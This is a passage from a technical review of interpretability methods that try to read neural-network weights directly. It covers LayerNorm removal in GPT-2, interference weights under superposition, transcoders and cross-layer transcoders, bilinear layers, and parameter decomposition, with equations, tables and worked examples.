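If the division by $\sigma$ isn't essential, one could remove it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, observed that $\sigma$ varies little between inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens, so he replaced it with a fixed average. Making this change in all of GPT-2 Small's normalization layers at once broke the model beyond repair, but changing one layer at a time, with a little more training after each step, worked. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 after a change, then recovered.

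The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, a broader collection, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million, and he doesn't expect anyone to accept such a gap in a production model.

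Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and added a penalty that keeps $\sigma$ similar across positions. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead fade out the chosen normalization layers together. They blend each layer with a fixed rescaling and slowly increase the rescaling's share. They tried this with and without the final normalization layer. The table gives losses on OpenWebText after fine-tuning.

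| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

The drop in performance is generally small, but there are odd exceptions. On the full Pile, Baroni and colleagues' XL model had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, so a handful of sequences must account for nearly all of the difference in average loss. Baroni and colleagues attribute this difference to extreme overconfidence on those sequences. Their other models were overconfident too.

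Kanavalau and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Doubling the residual stream doubles every logit unless a final normalization layer divides the change out. If the right token has a logit of 2 and its only competitor has 0, the model gives the right token a probability of 88%, which doubling the logits raises to 98%. Training can therefore enlarge the stream to lower the loss on tokens the model already gets right. A penalty that holds the size of the stream at a fixed target counteracts this, and their XL model with no normalization had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile.

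Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalization layers from a model of GPT-2 Small's size, which raised its loss by only 0.0087. The model's MLP and its replacement for softmax were already piecewise linear, so that software could check claims about its circuits. The model also received 5,000 extra training steps as part of the removal, which may have kept the increase in loss smaller.

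The gain for reading weights is real but limited. In Baroni and colleagues' models, the 49% error in estimating direct effects falls to zero because the path to the logits is linear. But *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to predict the effect of swapping activations, is no more accurate than before. Baroni and colleagues conclude that its errors probably come from the model's other nonlinearities.

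A GPT-2 without LayerNorm predicts text about as well as the original, but it is a different network. Its confidence neurons no longer have any effect, and the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token drops from 55% to 45%. Heimersheim says he doesn't know whether findings would carry over to the original model, so an explanation that passes the weight check in the modified network would still have to be tested on the original weights. None of these experiments used a model newer or larger than GPT-2 XL, so it's also unclear how much removing LayerNorm would hurt a current model's performance.

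### Why the weights overlap too

Even if a model had no normalization and the problem of the MLP were solved, its weights would still be hard to read because of *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, so features that share dimensions rarely interfere with each other. As a result, individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers try to undo superposition by finding the features themselves, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and then computing *virtual weights* between them. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one feature or component on another, computed by multiplying all the matrices in between.

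Finding the right features doesn't solve the problem, though, because the virtual weights between them still have to pass through the narrow stream. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, and suppose that the model only needs to pass each feature on unchanged. The virtual weights are the dot products of the directions:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

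The three 1s copy each feature to its own output. The six entries of −0.5 are there only because three directions can't all be at right angles in a plane. When one feature is active by itself, these entries don't affect the final result, because the ReLU turns (1, −0.5, −0.5) into the correct (1, 0, 0). When the first two features are active together, the entries cause errors, because the output before the ReLU is (0.5, 0.5, −1) and both features come out at half strength.

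It's possible to put a lower limit on the amount of unwanted weight. A matrix that passes through $m$ dimensions has rank at most $m$, and if it has $n$ rows and columns and 1s along its diagonal, its squared entries must add up to at least $n^2/m$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of that, so the average squared off-diagonal entry is at least

$$\frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n - m}{m(n-1)}$$

With 4,096 features and a stream of 256 dimensions, this is 0.0037, so a typical unwanted weight is about 0.06. That is small next to 1, but each feature has 4,095 unwanted weights. If they're spread like random noise, the largest will be around 0.2, and a real connection weaker than that would be hard to pick out by its size.

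Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using networks of the same kind with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained two networks from different random starts and plotted the virtual weights of one against those of the other. The weights required for the task were clearly positive in both networks, but the rest were unrelated between them. In a harder version, the network had to imitate random connections between 128 features using only 16 dimensions. The required and unrequired weights then overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah and colleagues present all these results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

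An *interference weight* can be defined in two ways. Under the first definition, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights that the model would have if it had enough capacity. Under the second, an interference weight is a virtual weight that exists because of superposition and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, which is tested by removing each weight separately and checking whether the loss gets worse.

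The first definition is closer to the intuition, but it is hard to apply if the ideal weights are unknown, and simple subtraction may not recover them. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network must multiply each of two features by 2. If it stores them in opposite directions along a single dimension, one weight of 2 serves both. Adding up a separate weight of 2 for each feature would wrongly give 4.

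Some overlaps are useful and so don't count as interference in this sense. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a small network can arrange their directions so that each helps reconstruct the other. An off-diagonal weight then carries useful information about which features occur together, and deleting it would raise the loss.

### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million

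Unlike a toy network, a language model doesn't come with a known answer. Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a model trained on real text, in the Transformer Circuits Thread study where they found the "IN"–"utions" connection. They built the simplest transformer they could, with one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalization, so every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices. For the MLP, they trained a *transcoder* (a wider, sparsely active layer that imitates the original) with 4,096 features, and added its errors back in so that the outputs stayed exact.

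They then multiplied out all the virtual weights. The 5,120 possible inputs consist of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Virtual weights from … to … | Size of table | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Inputs to transcoder features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Transcoder features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
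| Inputs to logits, through attention | 5,120 × 4,096 for each of 4 heads | 84 million |
| Inputs to transcoder features, through attention | 5,120 × 4,096 for each of 4 heads | 84 million |
| Inputs to inputs, setting where heads attend | 5,120 × 5,120 for each of 4 heads | 105 million |

The original model has about 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded version has about 331 million. Those 331 million all come from the same 2.9 million, so they can't vary independently. In particular, nobody can edit the original model to delete just one virtual weight.

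Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j) \,\big]$$

where $s$ is how active the weight's source is, $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. This approximates how far the predicted probabilities would move if the weight were gone. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ explains why a big weight can be idle. With an active source ($s = 1$), a weight of 2 to a token that has a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, and a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 500 times as much.

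*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. If the next token in the text is $t$, removing the weight changes the loss at that position by

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + \begin{cases} sw & \text{if } j = t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the weight from "IN" to "utions", the second part is always zero, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Since the weight is positive, the logarithm is negative whenever "IN" is the current token. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss every time, if only slightly, so it is harmful by definition.

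Turner and colleagues noticed this in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". The direct path most favours " Mrs", the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, while their scores for other tokens conflict. Someone reading any one of these tables from the top would mostly see high scores that the other paths cancel.

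Both scores depend on the probabilities $p_j$, which are available only by running the model on text. Helpfulness takes more computation to estimate, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate it for a sample of weights.

### When the largest weights are the right ones

Large virtual weights can be informative. One transcoder feature in the same model responds to Chinese text. Its largest virtual weights lead to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative ones suppress tokens such as " European". These large weights are also effective, so sorting by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

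Other features in the model are harder to read. One responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script ones down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

A reader who looked only for large positive weights would misread another feature, which is active on newlines in program code. Position has little effect on this feature, even though its largest incoming weights are from positions. Positions also reach it through attention, and that second input falls by about 0.99 for every 1 that the first rises, so the two add up to little more than a constant. The weight from the newline token itself is small, but other whitespace tokens have strongly negative weights. When the surrounding text looks like code, attention raises the feature's input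 for all of these tokens, including the newline, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to anything except the newline.

Work on larger models also finds many sensible connections. In a case study, *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the strongest weights between features with a circuit computed for the prompt "The team completed all". Two of the strong connections into one feature appear in both, but the circuit also contains connections that depend on the prompt. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to label features in Gemma-2-9B from their weights alone, then uses ablation to test the effects that the weights predict. The features it shows are a sample of those that passed all three of its weight-based tests, so the method should be expected to do well on them. Like the Chinese feature, these examples show that the top weights in a list are often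 meaningful, but a reader still can't tell in advance which lists to trust.

### How much can one throw away?

If most of the 331 million virtual weights were interference, deleting them might leave a list short enough for a person to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights starting with the least effective. Losses are in nats, and the full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing.

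| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

Most virtual weights have little effect, and removing the least effective ones does far less damage than removing the same number of the smallest ones. But 50 million weights is still 17 times as many as the original model has. Cutting the list to 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, badly hurt the model's performance.

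A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Some of those values are too close to zero to be sure of, but the clearly helpful weights still make up tens of percent of the sample. More weights could be removed if losing those that help only a little is acceptable. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the weights carry 90% of the total helpfulness and 13.6% carry 99%. That estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage than the sum of those effects.

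Harmful weights are a fairly minor problem in this model. In the sample, their total harm was about 8% of the total help, and the most effective weights were consistently helpful. The larger obstacle to reading the model is that so many weights help slightly.

There is some disagreement about whether an explanation may ignore interference weights. Under a strict reading of weight consistency, it's false to say that the model doesn't connect "IN" to "utions", because the connection exists and is the largest of its kind. The connection hardly ever changes a prediction, but that is true only on text like the training text. Olah and colleagues think that researchers concerned with AI safety can probably set these weights aside, because they're noise that training failed to remove. They also say that this claim needs serious scrutiny, and they mention a hypothesis that interference weights are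 one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. If that's right, the weights that seem easiest to ignore on ordinary text are the ones an attacker would use.

### Looking for a better basis

Turner and colleagues think the main problem is the units in which they wrote the weights: individual tokens, positions and transcoder features. The same matrix can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. In modular addition, for example, the embedding becomes sparse when its rows are written as waves. For language, they suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might have a similar effect, so that one weight could express a rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to a token that begins one".

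This hope is reasonable but so far unproven. In modular addition, researchers could guess from the structure of the task that waves were the right units, but nobody has an equivalent guess for English. Turner and colleagues' scores would at least help researchers recognize a good basis, since in such a basis they could discard the vast majority of weights with little loss.

Other approaches try to avoid the problem. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models in which nearly all weights are zero from the start, which makes them easier to read but less capable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns from data which virtual weights to keep. On the toy network with 128 features, it filtered out interference more cleanly than the other methods compared. Keeping only its top-ranked weights also gave a lower loss than keeping every weight, as one would expect if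 some of the discarded weights were harmful. A third group of methods splits the parameters themselves into parts, rather than starting from tokens and features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, nobody has yet tested whether these methods can separate real circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known.

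## Can transcoders and bilinear layers give circuits that hold for every input?

A circuit can hold for every input only if its connection strengths don't change with the input, and in an ordinary MLP layer they do. Researchers have tried training a transcoder, an easier-to-read substitute for the MLP layer, and building the model with *bilinear layers*, which multiply pairs of numbers instead of switching neurons on and off. Both give fixed connections between features, but a transcoder's connections may not match what the original network does, and bilinear layers can be read exactly only one at a time.

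### How a transcoder splits an effect in two

Suppose a researcher has features from before and after an MLP layer and wants to know what activates one of the later features. Swapping activations on one text might show that an earlier feature for Polish surnames matters. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that on another text, English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, and on a third, the Polish feature might have no effect. Because the path between the two features runs through many neurons, the researcher has to measure the effect again for each input.

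A transcoder replaces those neurons. For an input $x$ to the MLP layer, it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and there are usually far more features than entries in $x$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector $e_i$, which determines when it is active. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, which it then adds to the residual stream. Training minimizes

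$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes differences from the real layer's output. The second penalizes the total activation, so that only a few features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A sparse autoencoder has the same form, but its weights describe only what the stream contains, not what the MLP layer does to it.

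Now take feature $i$ in one layer and feature $j$ in a later one. With the transcoder in place, the stream that reaches the later layer includes the term $z_i d_i$. Feature $j$ takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, so feature $i$ contributes

$$z_i(x) \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The first factor depends on the text, but the second is the same for every input. For example, if $d_i = (2, 1)$ and $e_j = (3, -1)$, the connection strength is always 5. When feature $i$ has an activation of 0.4, it adds 2 to feature $j$'s input. If $j$ has an offset of −3 and receives nothing else, it turns on only when $z_i$ exceeds 0.6. So the connection's strength holds for every input, but its effect still depends on what else is in the text. The formula also leaves out normalization.

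For a path through an attention head, the fixed factor becomes $e_j^\top W_{OV}\, d_i$, and the head's attention weight multiplies the result. Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights from the running model without trying to explain them. To measure a token's effect on a feature, they multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The top tokens for one feature in GPT-2 Small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

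### Working out a feature without seeing the text

To test whether such connections are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from a transcoder in GPT-2 Small and tried to work out what each responds to without reading any text that activates it. They could look at token scores and fixed connections, and compute activations and circuits on particular texts as long as the words stayed hidden. This guards against a common bias, where researchers who have already seen the texts look only for connections that fit.

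One feature was strongly active at position 37 of a text hidden from the researchers. They traced its input at that position back to two first-layer features whose top tokens were variants of the semicolon. They traced its input from position 36 to a feature for years such as 1973 and 1967, from position 35 to features for surnames, and from position 31 to one for an opening bracket. They guessed that the first feature responds to semicolons in citations. When they looked at the texts, the semicolon at position 37 was in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

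The guess was right, but the weights weren't the only evidence for it. First-layer features often respond to a single token, so knowing which ones are active on a text nearly reveals its words. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise on other features under a stricter rule that barred this information. They also say that they did only a few case studies and that a more systematic analysis would give stronger evidence.

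Dunefsky and colleagues then turned to a circuit that other researchers had already studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 37. The earlier work had found MLP layer 10 important, so they used 100 prompts of this form to find which of that layer's transcoder features varied most. They traced the fixed connections into these features back to the first MLP layer, through an attention head in layer 9. The strongest connections came from features for two-digit numbers. This is unlikely to be chance, because only 100 of the 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. The layer 10 features respond to years in a certain range and raise the logits of later years.

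When fewer than 24 features were kept and the rest were set to zero, the transcoder did the task better than the original layer did with the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores for all the years about equally. The transcoder's explanation is simpler than one based on neurons, but it is only approximate because even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

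### Features that write to many layers

A model often repeats the same step in several layers. On a prompt that asks for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened such chains with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

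$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$. A feature $s$ now has one decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each layer it writes to. Its virtual weight to a later feature $t$ adds up those that come before $t$ reads the stream:

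$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

These weights are fixed too, but many of the largest are interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer research model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that were never active together. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by an average over text:

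$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\, a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

A connection now ranks highly only if the two features tend to be active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link with a feature for ultimate frisbee. But the average can also give a high rank to connections with tiny weights if their features often occur together. It also misses inhibition, because if $s$ always switches $t$ off, then $a_s a_t$ is always zero and the score is zero too, however strongly negative $V_{st}$ is. The ranking also depends on the text used.

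Restricting the inputs worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights then made sense without averaging. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" and for "7 + 8" both feed features that promote answers ending in 5. Reversing the activations of the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9. But the same change to the features for the 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

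### The weights belong to a substitute

The main objection is that $d_i$ and $e_j$ come from the transcoders, not from the network that researchers want to explain. The embedding and the $W_{OV}$ matrices in these products are the network's own, but the transcoders only approximate its MLP layers, so an explanation that fits the transcoders' weights may still be wrong about the network's.

Transcoders also imitate MLP layers imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest cross-layer transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7% for the largest on Haiku. When they replaced every MLP layer at once, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, although they had left out prompts where the model was very confident. They get the outputs to match exactly on a single prompt only by adding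 the errors back as constants and freezing attention and normalization. On a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the errors accounted for almost everything at the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Even a small error wouldn't show that a circuit matches the model's mechanism, since two different mechanisms can produce the same activations on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the results with their circuits' predictions. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their procedure almost guarantees that direct connections pass, so only effects that travel through an intermediate feature really test the circuits. In their case studies, they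 also changed groups of features together and usually reported results for the choice of layer that gave the largest effect.

The results were less favourable in a broader comparison, which applied the same disturbance to the original model and to the substitute for that prompt, then measured how similar the resulting changes were. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this measure. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not a reliable sign that a transcoder uses the model's own mechanism.

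*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the objection on a small model that computes Boolean logic through known steps. The transcoder represented multi-step computations as sums of single-step ones. It produced the right outputs with the wrong circuit, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this error.

The penalty on active features can favour a substitute that skips a step of the original computation. For example, if a model computes $u$ in its first layer and then computes $v$ from $u$ in its second, a faithful substitute needs two active features, one for each step. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single first-layer feature that writes both $u$ and $v$, which halves the number of active features and so lowers the penalty. But if someone erases $u$ between the layers, $v$ disappears from the original model and not from the substitute. The shorter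 Copenhagen chain may be an error of the same kind, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues mention. For real language models, the evidence is still preliminary. Ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, so at least one of them must be wrong, but the difference alone is not enough to tell which.

### A layer made of products

Pearce and colleagues avoid the substitute by changing the network. Many current language models use a *gated* MLP, which computes $P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big)$, where $W$, $V$ and $P$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$:

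$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

Entry $a$ of $g(x)$ is $(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are rows of $W$ and $V$. To read the layer, one chooses an output direction, such as the direction that raises the logit for one digit. That output is a weighted sum of the entries, with weights $u_a$ that come from $P$ and the chosen direction:

$$\sum_a u_a (w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a u_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

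Only the symmetric part of $Q$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}(Q + Q^\top)$, affects the result. The remainder $A$ satisfies $A^\top = -A$, so $x^\top A x$ equals its own negative and must be zero. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, which gives

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2$$

This decomposition is exact for every $x$. Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue determines how much a match raises or lowers the output. Because the match is squared, an input that matches the pattern's negative has the same effect.

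For example, take a layer whose two hidden entries are $x_1(x_1 - 2x_2)$ and $x_2 \cdot x_2$, and add them with equal weight. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(Q + Q^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The symmetric matrix has eigenvalue 2 for the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and eigenvalue 0 for $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is therefore

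$$2\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

When its inputs are 0 or 1, the layer computes XOR. The eigenvectors show that the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, although neither hidden entry looks like a difference.

### Digits and attacks read from the weights

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits, each with one bilinear layer. For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a few eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the top two eigenvectors detect the upper horizontal stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. Networks of the same size trained from different random starts had similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

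They also used a puzzle in which researchers had to work out the hidden rule behind a classifier's labels. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same labels, a single eigenvector with a large eigenvalue showed the target picture. The negative also counts as a match because the network squares the image's dot product with that eigenvector, which removes the sign. But the method doesn't work on the original puzzle's network, which wasn't bilinear.

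The eigenvectors also show where a classifier can go wrong. Without added noise in training, some of them put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Pearce and colleagues used such patterns to make images that mislead the classifier when someone adds them to a digit, without running the network or optimizing anything. An eigenvector for 3 may also overlap with eigenvectors for other digits, so they looked for an image $m_i$ that matches one eigenvector and none of the others in a chosen set:

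$$q_j \cdot m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pseudoinverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse, gives these images directly. Adding them lowered accuracy much more than adding shuffled versions with the same pixels, and the network classified more digits as 3. In the overfitted network, an attack worked even when it changed only edge pixels that fewer than 1% of the training images use. This is good evidence for reading weights, because the weights predicted behaviour on inputs unlike any in the data.

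### From digits to language

In a language model, useful output directions are harder to find. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, so their choice of what to explain depended on data, although their analysis of the layer didn't. In their main example, from a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one feature is active on words such as "not" and raises the logits of positive words such as "good". Its matrix $Q$ has large positive entries that pair negation features with features for negative words, and entries near zero for either kind alone. The feature therefore behaves like an AND gate, raising the logit of "good" when "not" is present and "bad" is expected.

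A product is the simplest case of such a gate, and

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The negation feature has nearly this pattern, with two outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66. When it is active, these two terms have a correlation of 0.66 with its activation. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also tested features more generally in models with up to 335 million parameters. Two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most features, again counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

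Those correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder. When the researchers trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So how simple the layer looks may depend on how well the autoencoder was trained.

The eigenvectors may also be the wrong units, because they are always perpendicular and meaningful patterns needn't be. If a layer adds the squares of two equally important patterns that are 45 degrees apart, its eigenvectors lie at 22.5 and 112.5 degrees from the first pattern. The formula is still exact, but its terms don't match the two patterns that the layer detects.

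The eigenvectors hold for every vector that enters one layer, but they don't give a circuit for the whole model that holds for every text. This is partly because stacking layers makes the terms more complex. One bilinear layer produces products of two inputs, a second can multiply those products together, and six in a row can produce terms with 64 factors. Attention and normalization still vary with the input, too.

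### What each method costs

Using bilinear layers reduces performance only slightly, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues compared the losses of bilinear layers and two gated layers, ReGLU and the widely used SwiGLU, in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
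| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but the bilinear model ran faster, which made up for it.

It may also be possible to convert an existing model. SwiGLU's nonlinear function is $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, which becomes $x/2$ when $\beta = 0$, making the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than a copy given the same extra training without conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. They used a single GPU. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, which is much faster than the GPU used for TinyLlama, though Gemma is eight times as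 large.

A transcoder leaves the original model unchanged, so researchers can use it to study any model whose activations they can record. The circuits they find with it are hypotheses to test on that model. Converting a model to bilinear layers produces a different network, as removing LayerNorm does. But a developer could deploy the converted model in place of the original, and an explanation read from its weights would then apply to the model in use. A substitute that changes the most likely next token on half of the test prompts couldn't replace the original in this way.

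## Can the weights themselves be split into mechanisms?

A transcoder's circuits describe the transcoder rather than the original model, and converting a model to bilinear layers produces a different model. *Parameter decomposition* tries to avoid both problems by writing the original weights as a sum of pieces, in the hope that each piece is one mechanism. In 2026, researchers split a small language model into about 10,000 pieces, many of which have a recognizable function. But the pieces fail the hardest version of the test meant to show they are real, and the researchers aren't sure how much of that test a good decomposition should pass.

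### What the pieces have to do

Write all the trained weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$. A decomposition is a list of vectors of the same length, called *parameter components*. Bushnaq and colleagues want them to meet four conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, the network needs only a few of them.
- Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
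- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last condition, one could call the whole network a single component and stop there.

The first condition does very little by itself. Take the 2×2 identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. Here are two of the many ways to split it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

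If every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split is better, because each input needs only one of its pieces but would need both pieces of the second. If every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split is better for the same reason. If inputs can point in any direction, nearly all of them need both pieces of either split, and it makes more sense to treat the matrix as one two-dimensional mechanism. All three decompositions add up to the same matrix, so choosing between them requires knowing the input data as well as the weights.

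### A lookup table that adds up to the weights

The third condition is unusual in requiring more than that the output stay the same when all the unneeded components are removed at once. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a deliberately useless decomposition that would pass that simpler test. For every input $x$ in the training data, it has a component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$ by itself and is declared the only one needed there. A final component, never needed, makes the sum of all the components exactly equal the network's weights. Each input then needs only one component, and removing all the others doesn't change the output. But the components are just a lookup table of the training data, which one can build without looking inside the network.

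For example, suppose a network with two weights computes $y = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, and the data consist of (1, 1) and (1, 2), with correct outputs 5 and 8. The invented weights (5, 0) give 5 on the first input, and (0, 4) give 8 on the second. Adding a leftover of (−3, −1) to these two brings the total back to the network's actual weights, (2, 3).

| Components kept | Weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 2) |
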